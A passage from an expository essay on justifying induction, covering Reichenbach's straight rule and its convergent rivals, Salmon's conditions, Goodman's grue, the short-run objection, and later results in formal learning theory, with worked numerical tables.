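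Schurz has since proved a version of the theorem for pools that grow forever, as long as the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially. A pool that gains one method every day meets this condition. He also has a version for some infinite pools, in which many methods make the same predictions. The theorem cannot be extended much further, because a pool that contains every possible series must double in size each day. The bound of 1.77 × √(ln K / n) then stays at about 1.47, which guarantees nothing, because success rates cannot differ by more than 1.

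This is a good answer to the worry about new inventions. But the pool that defeats Mia also contains Goodman methods for every possible date. Schurz has to leave most of these out to keep the pool manageable, so Bakshi's objection to excluding them as too complex also applies here.

### Forecasts and general laws

Scientists forecast the next event, but they also infer general claims, such as that bread nourishes people or that salt dissolves in water. Igor Douven, who supports Schurz's approach, used it to defend the belief that induction succeeds in general, including in the future. Sterkenburg objected that meta-induction justifies only forecasts for the next round.

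Schurz takes this objection more seriously than the complaint that his justification holds only for now. He answers it by extending the game so that players can forecast events far in the future, or whole series of events. Nobody can wait 100,000 years to check a forecast of an ice age, so he also lets players "forecast" past events, provided that nobody used knowledge of those events to design the method. A method can thus acquire a record for long intervals.

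Some of our knowledge of past events depends on induction. For example, scientists infer ancient temperatures from the oxygen in old layers of Greenland ice, using laws that they established by induction. Schurz replies that this is not circular, because those laws have their own record from experiments on a different question. But those experiments were recent, and nobody has observed whether the same relationship held 100,000 years ago. The record for long intervals therefore depends on extending a record for short ones.

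Schurz then uses a property called exchangeability as a sign that the combined forecasts support a general statement. A person's probabilities are exchangeable if they depend only on how many events of each kind the person has seen, not on the events' order or date. For example, after two A's in three events, the probability that any later event is an A must be the same whichever two of the three were A's. Someone with exchangeable probabilities treats the events as repetitions of one experiment with a fixed but unknown probability.

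He argues that we are justified in believing a general statement of this kind if the combined forecasts are roughly exchangeable in many different games, with different series and intervals. The pool must also contain the straight rule, which will converge on a fixed probability if there is one, and forecasters who always give a high probability to the same outcome, because they help to reveal changes in the probability. Suppose the probability of a tornado will rise from 0.1 to 0.9 in 50 years. A forecaster who always gives tornadoes a high probability will do badly in games about the near future and well in games about the distant future. The combined forecasts will then depend on the date, so they will not be exchangeable.

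To show that the straight rule will prevail if the probability is fixed, Schurz imagines an event with a probability of 0.7 and a pool of 100 methods. A rival forecasts 0.9 in 40 percent of rounds and otherwise agrees with the straight rule. He calculates that after 1,000 rounds the straight rule should have at least 11,638 times the rival's weight. That figure is too high, because his formula includes a term that should cancel out. With squared distance as the measure, a forecast that is 0.2 too high adds an average of 0.04 to the loss in that round, whatever the true probability is. The correct ratio is about 18 after 1,000 rounds, and it passes 10,000 only after nearly 10,000 rounds. The straight rule still prevails, but only over a much longer record than he calculates.

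Even then, Schurz limits the result to what he calls weak generalisations, which cover only the period for which people can test forecasts. He thinks biologists who say all ravens are black are talking about roughly the next thousand or ten thousand years, since a mutation could change the colour. Chemists who say salt dissolves in water mean that it always will. Meta-induction cannot distinguish between a law that holds forever and one that holds only for the testable future, because both have the same record.

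The unlimited law is simpler, and Schurz suggests that players could include simplicity in the score. But he admits that simplicity would make the law more convenient without making it more likely to be true. Scientists who believe that salt will always dissolve also think they know why, because they can derive it from the physics of water and salt. This is an inference to the best explanation, and Schurz accepts that its justification is controversial and requires principles that meta-induction does not provide.

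## Why the straight rule and not the many others that converge?

Reichenbach, like Schurz, appealed to simplicity. He used it to defend the straight rule against rules that add a correction that shrinks to zero and so converge to the same limits. Salmon objected that Reichenbach's argument has the serious defect of "equally justifying too wide a variety of rules".

### A rule for every posit

An asymptotic rule posits h(n) + c(n) after n events, where c(n) is a correction that shrinks to zero as n grows. The straight rule is the case where c(n) is always 0. One extra step extends the convergence proof to all of these rules. If the series has the limit p, then for any ε > 0 there is an event after which h(n) stays within ε/2 of p and c(n) stays smaller than ε/2 in absolute value, so the posit stays within ε of p.

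In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the correction is (1 − 2h(n))/n, which is negative when the observed frequency h(n) is above 1/2 and positive when it is below. For the nine coin tosses used earlier, the two rules give the following posits for heads.

| Toss | Result | Straight rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 | Heads | 1.000 | 0.500 |
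| 3 | Tails | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| 4 | Tails | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 5 | Heads | 0.600 | 0.560 |
| 6 | Tails | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 7 | Tails | 0.429 | 0.449 |
| 8 | Tails | 0.375 | 0.406 |
| 9 | Heads | 0.444 | 0.457 |

Both rules converge to the limit. If the limit is 1/2, the corrected rule is at least as close to it as the straight rule after every toss, but if the limit is 0.9, the straight rule is closer after each of the first three tosses.

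The proof does not limit how large the correction can be at the start. Suppose someone has counted 33 A's in 100 events but wants to posit 0.9. They can adopt the rule of positing 0.9 for the first 1,000 events and the observed frequency after that. The correction is 0.57 at the 100th event and 0 from the 1,001st on, so the rule is asymptotic and its posits will converge to the limit if there is one. In the same way, for any sample and any value between 0 and 1, some convergent rule posits that value.

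Every value other than 0.33 also belongs to a procedure that finds the limit, which undermines Reichenbach's reason for betting on 0.33 after 100 events. A person who adds 0.1 today can still stop adding it later, and nothing in the argument requires them to stop by a particular event. They could plan to stop at the billionth event and so add 0.1 to every estimate they make in their lifetime.

### Laplace's and Carnap's rules

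Few people would want to posit 0.9 in this case, but some of the other asymptotic rules have serious defenders. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published one in 1814. If m of n events have been of some kind, his rule gives the next event a probability of (m + 1)/(n + 2) of being of that kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* explains that Laplace thought of probability as partly a measure of our ignorance. His rule gives 1/2 when nobody has observed anything. Assuming that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, he used the rule to put the odds of it rising tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one.

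Carnap developed a whole family of rules, which give the probability

(m + L/k)/(n + L)

where k is the number of kinds of outcome and L is a number that the user chooses. The formula treats the user as if they had already seen L extra events, divided equally among the k kinds. A large L means that they need a lot of evidence to move far from 1/k. Laplace's rule is the case where L and k are both 2, and the straight rule is the case where L is 0.

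Suppose three of the first four balls drawn from an urn, with replacement, are white. The straight rule gives 3/4, or 0.75, for white. Laplace's rule gives 4/6, or 0.667. Carnap's formula with L = 10 and k = 2 gives 8/14, or 0.571. Laplace and Carnap were calculating the probability that the next ball is white, but the same numbers can serve as posits about the limit. If three quarters of the balls drawn continue to be white, all three rules converge to 0.75.

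| Draws | White | Straight rule | Laplace (L = 2) | L = 10 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.571 | 0.510 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.750 | 0.738 | 0.700 | 0.571 |
| 400 | 300 | 0.750 | 0.749 | 0.744 | 0.700 |
| 4,000 | 3,000 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.749 | 0.744 |

Statisticians still disagree about which of these rules to use. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, explain that Laplace's figure is the right estimate for someone who starts by treating every possible share of white balls as equally likely. They compare it with the straight rule's estimate, which makes the observed draws most probable (0.75 here), and with one based on a different starting assumption by Harold Jeffreys (0.7 here). They propose their own solution and quote the statistician Bradley Efron, who called the question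 of how to start without prior information "the most important unresolved problem in statistical inference".

Venn thought Laplace's rule was hard to take seriously because it gives odds of 2 to 1 after a single observation. If the first shark someone sees has a pilot fish beside it, the rule makes it twice as likely as not that the next one will too. But the straight rule is much more extreme, since after one shark it posits that the limiting frequency is 1. Reichenbach could answer that this posit is blind, so it comes with no odds. That avoids Venn's complaint, but then he cannot say the posit is better supported than Laplace's.

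### Smallest risk and descriptive simplicity

In 1938, Reichenbach acknowledged that a well-chosen correction would give better posits early in the series, as a good clairvoyant's forecasts would, while a badly chosen one would delay convergence. If we choose a correction arbitrarily, we do not know which it will do. He concluded that a correction of zero is "the value of the smallest risk", because any other value may make convergence worse.

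Adding an unknown correction to the observed frequency may make the posit worse, but so may leaving it out. After 33 A's in 100 events, a posit of 0.43 is closer than 0.33 to any limit above 0.38, and the record is compatible with limits both above and below 0.38. Reichenbach's premise is that we know nothing about the correction, so we do not know whether the straight rule is better or worse than the corrected one. This ignorance does not make the straight rule the safer choice.

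We can also compare rules by their risk, and one way to measure risk is by the largest possible error. If the observed frequency is 0.33 and the limit could be anything from 0 to 1, a posit of 0.33 could be wrong by as much as 0.67, while a posit of 0.5 could be wrong by at most 0.5. By this measure, the safest asymptotic rule is to posit 1/2 for as long as possible.

Statisticians usually measure risk by the average squared error. Suppose that every draw from the urn has the same chance of producing a white ball, and that many people each draw four balls and make a posit. If the share of white balls is x, the average squared error of the straight rule is x(1 − x)/4. For Laplace's rule it is (4x(1 − x) + (1 − 2x)²)/36, which equals 1/36 whatever x is.

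| Share of white balls | Straight rule | Laplace's rule | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.028 | 0.005 |
| 0.75 | 0.047 | 0.028 | 0.036 |
| 0.9 | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.128 |

The straight rule does better than Laplace's only if fewer than about 13 percent or more than about 87 percent of the balls are white. Which rule has the smallest risk therefore depends on the proportion of white balls in the urn. Reichenbach could object that the calculation assumes a constant chance, which his observer has no right to assume. But without some such assumption there are no average errors to compare, so he still could not support his claim about risk this way.

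His other reply was that the straight rule is simpler. In *The Theory of Probability*, he appealed to descriptive simplicity, which concerns only how easy a description is to use. For example, "one in four tosses is heads" and "there are three times as many tails as heads" are equivalent, so we can choose whichever is more convenient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon* contrasts this with inductive simplicity, where we choose between hypotheses that are not equivalent and believe that the simpler one is more likely to be true. Reichenbach could not use inductive simplicity, because that belief would itself need a justification.

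Salmon objected that descriptive simplicity applies to statements and not to rules. Even if it did apply to rules, they would have to be equivalent, and he wrote that the asymptotic rules "are not in any sense empirically equivalent". Each of them eventually comes within any given margin of the straight rule, but however many events we have observed, some of them still give posits close to 0 and others give posits close to 1. Someone who acts on a posit of 0.33 will refuse bets that someone who acts on 0.9 will accept, so the rules differ in more than wording.

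Reichenbach's reply succeeds if we care only about finding the limit eventually. Every asymptotic rule then serves that aim equally well, and we may choose the most convenient. But the choice of 0.33 over 0.9 today is then also a matter of convenience.

### Salmon's two conditions

Salmon thought Reichenbach's approach was right but needed more conditions, which he worked on from the mid-1950s. In *On Vindicating Induction* (1963), he used two of them to argue that the alternatives to the straight rule lead to contradictions.

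He called the first of these conditions normalizing. It requires that no posit be negative and that the posits for a set of outcomes add up to 1 if exactly one of the outcomes has to happen. The limits add up to 1 if they exist, so posits that do not add up to 1 cannot all be correct, whatever events follow.

The posits for all possible outcomes must sum to 1, which excludes every rule that adds the same nonzero correction to each outcome's observed frequency. Suppose the correction is 1/n, where n is the number of observations, and three of four balls were white. The posit for white is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, and the posit for not white is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, for a total of 1.5. In general, k outcomes with the same correction c give a total of 1 + kc, which equals 1 only if c is 0.

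The correction (1 − 2h(n))/n from the coin example is harder to exclude. With two outcomes, it adds to one posit what it takes from the other, so the posits add up to 1. But if the urn may also contain green balls, and the four draws were three white, one black and no green, the posits are 0.625, 0.375 and 0.25, which add up to 1.25.

Carnap's formula always meets the normalizing condition because it takes the number of outcomes into account. Salmon excluded it with his other condition, linguistic invariance, which requires posits to depend on the evidence rather than on the language used to describe it.

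Suppose L is 2 and we describe the balls as white or not white, so k is 2. After three white balls in four draws, the formula gives (3 + 1)/6 = 0.667 for white. If we instead divide the non-white balls into two colours, k is 3 and the formula gives (3 + 2/3)/6 = 0.611. With ten colour words it gives 0.533, and as the number of words grows it approaches 0.5. The posit for white changes even though the draws are the same. The straight rule gives 3/4 in every case, because it uses only the number of white balls and the number of draws. It is Carnap's rule with L = 0, and the only one of his rules whose posits don't depend on the number of colour words.

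According to Michalos's *Descriptive Completeness and Linguistic Variance*, the philosopher Keith Lehrer proposed saving rules like Carnap's by excluding some languages. If there were one correct list of colours, k would be fixed and the conflict would not arise. A fixed k is reasonable for a die, which we know has six sides. But Reichenbach wanted to justify induction for someone who does not yet know what kinds of things there are, and so has no correct list.

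A short argument shows why conditions like Salmon's lead to the straight rule. Suppose the posit for an outcome depends only on how often it has occurred and how many draws there have been. The posits must still add up to 1 when we add a word for a colour nobody has drawn, so the posit for 0 out of 4 is 0. If four draws produce four different colours, the four posits are equal and add up to 1, so the posit for 1 out of 4 is 1/4. If three are white and one is black, black gets 1/4, so white gets 3/4. The same argument works for any number of draws.

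### Rules that pass both conditions

The argument depends on its first assumption, that only the two numbers matter. Some asymptotic rules that violate this assumption still pass both of Salmon's tests.

One of them posits 0.9 for A for the first 1,000 events and divides the remaining 0.1 among the other outcomes in proportion to how often each has occurred. After that, it follows the observed frequencies. The posits always add up to 1, and renaming or subdividing the other outcomes does not change the posit for A. The rule treats A differently from the other outcomes for no reason, but neither condition forbids that.

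Another rule posits the frequency of A in the more recent half of the record, so after 100 events it uses only the last 50. If the frequency of A has a limit p, its posits converge to p. For an even number of events, the frequency in the recent half is 2h(n) − h(n/2), and when h(n) and h(n/2) are both close to p, this is close to 2p − p = p. The posits add up to 1 and do not depend on the language, but they do depend on the order of events. If the four draws were white, white, white and black, in that order, the rule gives 0.5 for white. If the black ball came first, it gives 1. The straight rule gives 0.75 either way.

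In a 1965 reply to Salmon and in later work, Ian Hacking found the gap in Salmon's argument. He showed that three conditions are together necessary and sufficient to single out the straight rule from the asymptotic rules (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Two are stronger versions of Salmon's conditions. The third, symmetry, requires that the order of the observations make no difference to the posit. Schurz later used this property, exchangeability, as a sign that forecasts support a general statement.

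Symmetry caused trouble for Salmon because he shared Reichenbach's view of probability. Someone who thinks of probabilities as a person's degrees of confidence can report that the order of the observations makes no difference to their confidence. For Salmon, saying that order does not matter is a claim about the world. It is plausible for draws from an urn but wrong for a person learning to play darts, whose last 50 throws are a better guide than their first 50. We know this from experience, but Reichenbach was trying to justify the first inductions, before anyone has such experience, so he could not assume symmetry.

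### Grue

The straight rule also has a problem with language, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman described in the mid-1950s in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. He invented the word "grue" for any object that is examined before a certain time T and is green, or is not examined before T and is blue. If T is still in the future and people have examined 100 emeralds, all of them green, then all 100 were also grue.

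From the same evidence, the straight rule gives a posit of 1 for the limiting frequency of green emeralds and also for the limiting frequency of grue ones. These posits contradict each other, because an emerald first examined after T is grue only if it is blue. If almost all later emeralds are green, almost none of them are grue.

Hitchcock (2017) explains in *Introductory Essay* that the rule "all observed A's have been B's, so the next A will be a B" is inconsistent if we apply it to every A and B. Unlike with modus ponens, we have to say which terms the rule applies to before we can try to justify it.

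Russell's invented classes and Pincock's "smelts" raised the same difficulty, and Reichenbach's reply to Russell applies here too. Suppose all emeralds are green, and people had examined exactly 100 of them by time T. Someone who applies the straight rule to "grue" will correct their posits as they examine more emeralds. If we assume that every emerald is either green or blue, we can translate their posits about grue into posits about green.

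| Emeralds examined | Frequency of green | Frequency of grue | Posit for green, derived from grue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

They find the right limit in the end, as Reichenbach said. But an asymptotic rule for green emeralds would give the same last column if its correction were −100/n from the 100th emerald on. Using an odd word with the straight rule therefore has the same effect as using an ordinary word with an odd rule, so excluding the odd rules achieves nothing if people can still use any word they like.

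Waiting until T does not solve the problem either. There is a word like "grue" for every possible date, just as there is a Goodman method for every date, and the convergence proof applies to each of these words as much as to "green".

### Can we restrict the straight rule to ordinary words?

Hitchcock notes that Salmon considered an answer to Goodman's "grue" problem a necessary part of his vindication. Salmon's own condition of linguistic invariance requires that posits not depend on the language, but a person who describes emeralds as grue reaches a different posit from someone who describes them as green. In 1963 he argued that the straight rule does not lead to contradictions if we suitably restrict the terms we use with it. He could hardly object on principle to Lehrer's plan of excluding some languages, since he also had to exclude some words.

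Goodman argued that we cannot rule out "grue" by excluding words whose definitions mention a particular time, because which words those are depends on the language we start with. He defined an object as "bleen" if somebody examines it before T and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before T and it is green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as grue if examined before T and bleen otherwise, so for them the definition of "green" mentions a time.

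Salmon restricted basic inductions to words that people can learn from examples, without a verbal definition. We can teach a child "green" by pointing at leaves and emeralds, but we cannot teach "grue" this way, because a child who saw only examples from before T would go on to apply the word to green things afterwards. The child would have to know the date to use "grue" correctly. This difference between the two words does not depend on which one we learned first.

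But it is a difference in how people learn words, and it is not clear why the color of emeralds should depend on it. The child extends "green" to new objects because they look like the old ones to human eyes. If we apply the straight rule only to properties whose instances look similar to us, we are betting that nature's regularities follow our sense of similarity. Perhaps they do, but convergence does not support this bet, and the evidence for it comes from earlier inductions.

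Brian Skyrms, who later raised the objection about the two levels of induction, replied to Salmon in the July 1965 issue of *Philosophy of Science*, alongside Hacking's reply. He found the case for linguistic invariance unimpressive. He also argued that neither Salmon's solution nor any other based on banning strange words can protect rules like the straight rule from Goodman's paradox. In his view, the trouble goes back to Reichenbach's choice to look for limits, because the case for that aim already depends on the availability of terms that produce paradoxes much like Goodman's.

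A ban on strange words could also exclude true hypotheses. At ordinary pressure, carbon turns directly from a solid into a vapour at more than 3,600 degrees without melting, so the person who used "smelts" was right about it, though only by luck. Things sometimes behave differently outside the range that people have tested, and a rule against describing such changes would prevent us from discovering them.

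Goodman's own solution was to favour words that people have used for successful generalisations in the past. He called this history entrenchment, and "green" has it while "grue" does not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that this would make science too conservative, because a new scientific term has no history. Reichenbach could not have adopted this solution in any case. If a word's history is evidence that it will serve us well in future, we have used induction to choose the words for induction. If it is not evidence, we are only following custom, which is how Hume explained induction.

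### What Salmon held in 1991

Nearly thirty years later, Salmon (1991) returned to the subject in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*. He acknowledged that Reichenbach's arguments had not persuaded most philosophers, but maintained that the programme could succeed with certain additions.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salmon called Reichenbach's appeal to descriptive simplicity "unavailing" but kept the normalizing conditions. He now based invariance on a different sort of simplicity, which John Clendinnen had suggested to him and which applies to rules instead of statements. Clendinnen advised adopting the simplest system of predictive rules that fits the known facts and that those facts exemplify. Salmon considered this important progress but admitted that these conditions "did not do the whole job", because they do not establish symmetry.

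To handle symmetry, Salmon used Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery, which concerns how people arrive at a hypothesis, and the context of justification, which concerns the support for it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream and then test it in a laboratory, and the dream does not count against the idea. Salmon proposed that the observer similarly bets that the order of events does not matter, without justifying this in advance, and then tests it.

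Testing whether order matters is in the spirit of Reichenbach's blind posits, and it spares the observer from assuming anything about the world. But the tests can only use the record so far. Suppose that, of 1,000 balls drawn, about the same share of the first 500 and the last 500 were white. This shows that order has made little difference up to now. To extend that result to later draws, the observer must again choose between the straight rule and its rivals. Someone who distrusts symmetry can use a rule that gives weight to order at this level as well, and it will also converge. The same problem arises with "grue", since we can test it only for dates that have passed.

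## What the long run settles about the next case

Even if everyone agreed to use the straight rule and to apply it only to ordinary words, the convergence proof would not show whether the next loaf will nourish them. It covers what happens after enough loaves, without fixing how many are enough. Salmon raised this objection in *The Foundations of Scientific Inference* (1966), and Laurence BonJour, an American philosopher who defends induction by pure reason, raised it again in 1998. Henderson explains that the objection matters because people use induction in the short run, so that is where it needs a justification.

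### A proof without a date

If the first 1,000 events in a series are A's and no later event is, the relative frequency of A has a limit of 0. But someone using the straight rule posits a limit of 1 after the 1,000th event and then lowers that posit very slowly.

| Events so far | Events since the last A | Posit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1,100 | 100 | 0.909 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.500 |
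| 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.100 |
| 20,000 | 19,000 | 0.050 |

If the events are loaves and this person eats one a day, they posit a limit of 1 after less than three years and need another 52 years to come within 0.05 of the right limit. Someone who bet on A whenever the posit was above 1/2 would lose the first 1,000 bets after the last A. A longer run of A's makes the recovery slower. After a million A's, the posit doesn't come within 0.05 of the limit until the 20 millionth event.

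Any finite record is compatible with every limit, so no sample can exclude such a series. For the same reason, there is no general date by which the posits are close to the limit. If someone claimed that the straight rule's posits are within 0.05 of the limit from the billionth event on, in every series that has a limit, a series with a billion A's and then none would refute the claim. We could refute any other date in the same way. Schurz's bounds for meta-induction do hold after a given number of rounds, but they only compare the player with the other methods in the pool.

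Even knowing the limit would not be enough to predict the next case, because changing any finite number of events in a series leaves the limit the same. A person who knew that 90 percent of loaves nourish in the long run could meet only bad loaves for the rest of their life without being wrong about the limit. To make a prediction, they also need a rule of betting on a few cases as though the long-run frequency already held there, and the convergence proof does not support that rule.

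### The practical limit

In 1938, Reichenbach considered the complaint that his definition of predictability demands too little, since human lives are short and people only observe finite series. He agreed that some series may converge so late that nobody sees any sign of it, and that for us such a series is like one without a limit. But he thought his argument could allow for late convergence because it already allowed for series without a limit. His example was a fisherman in unexplored waters, who should cast his net even though nobody can tell him whether he will catch anything.

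Reichenbach then replaced the limit with a "practical limit." A series has a practical limit if its frequency comes close enough to some value, and stays there, within the range of events that people can observe. The series with 1,000 A's has the practical limit 0 for people who can observe 100,000 events, but none for people who can observe only 2,000, because the frequency is still falling when they stop. A series may also have a practical limit without a mathematical one, for example if its frequency stays near 1/3 for as long as anyone can observe it and then fluctuates without settling.

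The same argument applies to practical limits. If a series has a practical limit, people using the straight rule will find it, and if it has none, nobody will. The new aim also rules out some of the straight rule's rivals. Someone who posits 0.9 for the first billion events, and the observed frequency after that, will find every mathematical limit, but if nobody can observe a billion events, they will miss every practical limit that is not close to 0.9. Laplace's rule is harder to exclude, because from the 98th event on it differs from the straight rule by at most 0.01 and so finds practical limits about as well.

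But late convergence is less like having no limit than Reichenbach thought. No method can find a limit that doesn't exist, but when a series converges too late for the straight rule, another method may still find the limit in time. Suppose people can observe only 2,000 events of the series with 1,000 A's, and one of them always posits 0 and predicts that the next event will not be an A. This person has the right limit from the start and correctly predicts each of the last 1,000 events, while someone who follows the straight rule loses every bet on them.

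Reichenbach's answer to Hertz was that people can find a successful forecaster by keeping a record. Here, too, the record comes too late. The forecaster's first 1,000 predictions were all wrong and the next 1,000 all right, so the hit rate reaches 1/2 only at the 2,000th event, when nothing is left to observe. Reichenbach could still insist that the forecaster has not found a practical limit, because the series has none. That is true by definition, but it makes finding a practical limit a less attractive aim, since most people would rather have the forecaster's last 1,000 predictions.

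The surviving guarantee is that if the frequency settles while people are still watching, their posits will settle with it. It does not cover the posits they make before then. People who can observe 100,000 events of this series still posit 1 after the 1,000th, although the practical limit is 0. The guarantee is also less useful the later the frequency settles. After the last observable event, the observed frequency is exactly the frequency among all the events people will ever see, but it can no longer help them predict anything.

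### Concatenated inductions

Reichenbach accepted that, because convergence can come late, we need methods that reach the limit sooner. He thought science already had them in what he called concatenated inductions, which are linked inductions where people apply the straight rule to the results of its earlier applications.

One of Reichenbach's examples is the melting of carbon, which nobody had liquefied at the time. Chemists could make a table with a row for each substance, recording whether it is solid or liquid at higher and higher temperatures. The rows for copper and iron change from solid to liquid and stay liquid, while the row for carbon is solid throughout. If chemists apply the straight rule along that row, they will posit that carbon never melts. But if they compare the rows, they will find that nearly all of them end in melting, and posit that the row for carbon will too.

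Reichenbach thought that chemists were right to trust the comparison between carbon and other substances. If they had heated 50 substances and 49 had melted, they could assign a weight of 49/50 to the posit that a substance melts at some temperature. That weight would give them a reason to correct their earlier blind posit that carbon never melts. The correction can mislead, however, since carbon does not melt at ordinary pressure.

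A critic could say that chemists do not just count rows, because they know from atomic theory that heat breaks up the structure of solids. Reichenbach replied that such theories are themselves concatenated inductions. Galileo generalised from measurements of falling bodies and Kepler from the positions of Mars. Newton then found one formula that fits both, so observations of planets became evidence about falling stones, and vice versa. Reichenbach thought this was why scientists became more certain of both laws after Newton's discovery.

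Reichenbach was much more cautious about evidence from a single source. A physicist who has only one set of measurements can draw a smooth curve through them, but should not extend it far beyond them. Reichenbach wrote that the physicist "must renounce any hypothesis concerning extrapolations". This seems at odds with his rule for positing the limit of an endless series from its first few events. He could reply that the posit is only a wager, but the contrast suggests that he relied on concatenated inductions for most of the confidence people have in particular predictions.

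### When the urns overrule the sample

Reichenbach's clearest example of such a correction uses three urns in which 1/4, 2/4 and 3/4 of the balls are white, but nobody knows which urn is which. Someone chooses an urn, draws a ball four times, putting it back each time, and gets three white balls and one black one. The straight rule gives a posit of 3/4 for the limiting frequency of white. How good is this posit?

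In the urn where 1/4 of the balls are white, the chance of drawing three white balls and then a black one is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/256. For the other two urns, the same calculation gives 16/256 and 27/256. The black ball could also have come first, second or third, but this multiplies all three chances by four, so their ratio stays the same. If people repeat the procedure many times and choose each urn equally often, then among the cases with three white balls, the three urns will occur in the proportion 3 : 16 : 27. These numbers add up to 46, so the urn with 3/4 white has a weight of 27/46.

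Now suppose that 19 of 20 urns have 1/4 white balls and the other has 3/4. The 19 urns get 19 × 3 = 57 shares and the other gets 27, so the weight of the posit 3/4 falls to 27/84, or 9/28.

| Share of white balls | Chance of the four draws, in one order | Weight with three urns | Weight with 20 urns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3/256 | 3/46 = 0.065 | 57/84 = 0.679 |
| 2/4 | 16/256 | 16/46 = 0.348 | no such urn |
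| 3/4 | 27/256 | 27/46 = 0.587 | 27/84 = 0.321 |

With three urns, the straight rule's posit also has the greatest weight. With 20 urns, Reichenbach advised positing 1/4 and treating the three white balls as a chance exception. In the 20-urn case, the probability that the next ball is white is 0.679 × 1/4 + 0.321 × 3/4, or about 0.41, so betting on white because three of the last four balls were white is a mistake.

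More draws can reverse the correction. If six of the first eight balls are white, that result is 81 times as likely from the 3/4 urn as from any one of the 1/4 urns, and the weight of the 3/4 urn rises to 81/100. Knowledge about the urns is most useful for small samples, where the convergence proof does not help.

Reichenbach pointed out that his example takes for granted which shares of white balls are possible and how often people choose each urn. Somebody might have learned this by opening 20 urns and finding that 19 had 1/4 white balls. To apply this result to the urn in front of them, they have to posit that the same proportion holds for unopened urns. As with the measurements of the gravitational constant, the posit at the highest level is still blind.

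That blind posit affects every weight below it. With only these two kinds of urn, the straight rule's posit of 3/4 has the greater weight as long as more than one urn in ten has 3/4 white balls. If half do, its weight is 0.9. Someone who uses a different convergent rule to estimate that proportion can therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the next ball from the same 20 urns and four draws.

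The series with 1,000 A's has a counterpart here, in which the first 1,000 urns have mostly black balls and all later ones mostly white. Concatenated inductions explain well how scientists can be right to distrust a small sample, but they move the short-run objection from the single series to the largest recorded collection of series, where it still applies.

### Getting there quickly

Kelly (1991), in *Reichenbach, induction, and discovery*, wrote that Reichenbach's pragmatic vindication had almost no following among philosophers but had inspired formal learning theory, which combines his standard of success with techniques from logic and the theory of computation. Reichenbach's student Hilary Putnam extended the standard from frequencies to other questions by studying methods that are certain to settle on the right answer eventually. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, calls the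 wider tradition convergentism and traces it to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce.

Schulte (2001), in *Means-Ends Epistemology*, argues that learning theorists can meet the short-run objection without giving up Reichenbach's approach. Besides finding the truth eventually, people want to find it quickly and without changing their minds too often, and these further aims limit how a method that serves them can behave in the short run.

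In 1994 the philosopher Cory Juhl proved that the straight rule is speed-optimal, meaning that it converges and no convergent method is faster. One method is faster than another if it beats the other on at least one series and the other never beats it. For a given margin, one method beats another on a series if its posits come within that margin of the limit, and stay there, starting at an earlier event.

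This does not make the straight rule the fastest method, because no method is fastest. Someone who starts by positing 1/2 will be ahead of the straight rule if the limit is 1/2 and behind it if the limit is 1. A speed-optimal method can also be extremely slow. In the series with 1,000 A's, the straight rule is speed-optimal but takes 20,000 events to come within 0.05 of the limit.

Juhl's proof covers every convergent rule whose posit never falls when an A occurs and never rises when something else does. Laplace's and Carnap's rules have this property, so speed gives no reason to prefer the straight rule to them. Speed does exclude some other rules. Suppose Vera follows the straight rule, except that after two events with no A she posits 0.5 instead of 0. If the first event is not an A, she posits 0, but after the second she will posit 0.5 whatever happens, since one A in two events also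 gives 0.5. She would have done better to posit 0.5 after the first event. In the alternating series not-A, A, not-A, A, ..., this would have brought her within 0.2 of the limit one event sooner, and it would not have made her slower in any series.

Juhl did not know whether speed-optimality restricts people's short-run posits, but thought such a restriction would answer the main intuitive objection to Reichenbach. Nielsen and Wofsey (2019), in *Speed-Optimal Induction and Dynamic Coherence*, proved that speed-optimality does restrict short-run posits. A person's posits are dynamically coherent if each lies within the range of the posits they might make next. Vera's 0 is incoherent because both of her possible next posits are 0.5. Nielsen and Wofsey showed that people can continue a finite pattern of posits in a speed-optimal way if and only if the pattern is dynamically coherent.

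Their result excludes one of the most troublesome asymptotic rules, which posits 0.9 for the first 1,000 events and the observed frequency after that. If a third of the first 1,000 events were A's, the next posit will be about 0.33 whatever happens, so positing 0.9 at the 1,000th event is incoherent.

But a less abrupt rule gives the same posit today. Suppose someone acts as if they had already seen 957 A's and 43 other events before the series began. After 33 A's in 100 events, they posit (33 + 957)/(100 + 1,000), or 0.9. Their posits rise with each A, fall with each other event and converge to the limit, so this rule is speed-optimal and dynamically coherent. By changing the number of imaginary events, they could reach any other value between 0 and 1. Dynamic coherence restricts how a person's posits fit together, so a single posit cannot violate it. This meets Juhl's challenge, but someone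 who has seen 33 A's in 100 events still has no reason to posit 0.33 rather than 0.9.

Skyrms had found a related result about degrees of belief, as Nielsen and Wofsey explain. People whose degrees of belief are dynamically coherent must expect those beliefs to settle down in the long run, so they cannot consistently maintain that nature has no regularities. This rules out an extreme form of scepticism, but not the more common worry that there are regularities and our present beliefs are far from them.

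### Changing one's mind as little as possible

The aim of changing one's mind as rarely as possible gives more definite advice. Suppose scientists examine emeralds one at a time, and either all emeralds are green or they are green up to some point and blue from then on. There is one hypothesis for each possible date of the change, just as there is a word like "grue" for each date. After 100 green emeralds, Ana concludes that all emeralds are green. Ben concludes that they will be blue from the 150th on.

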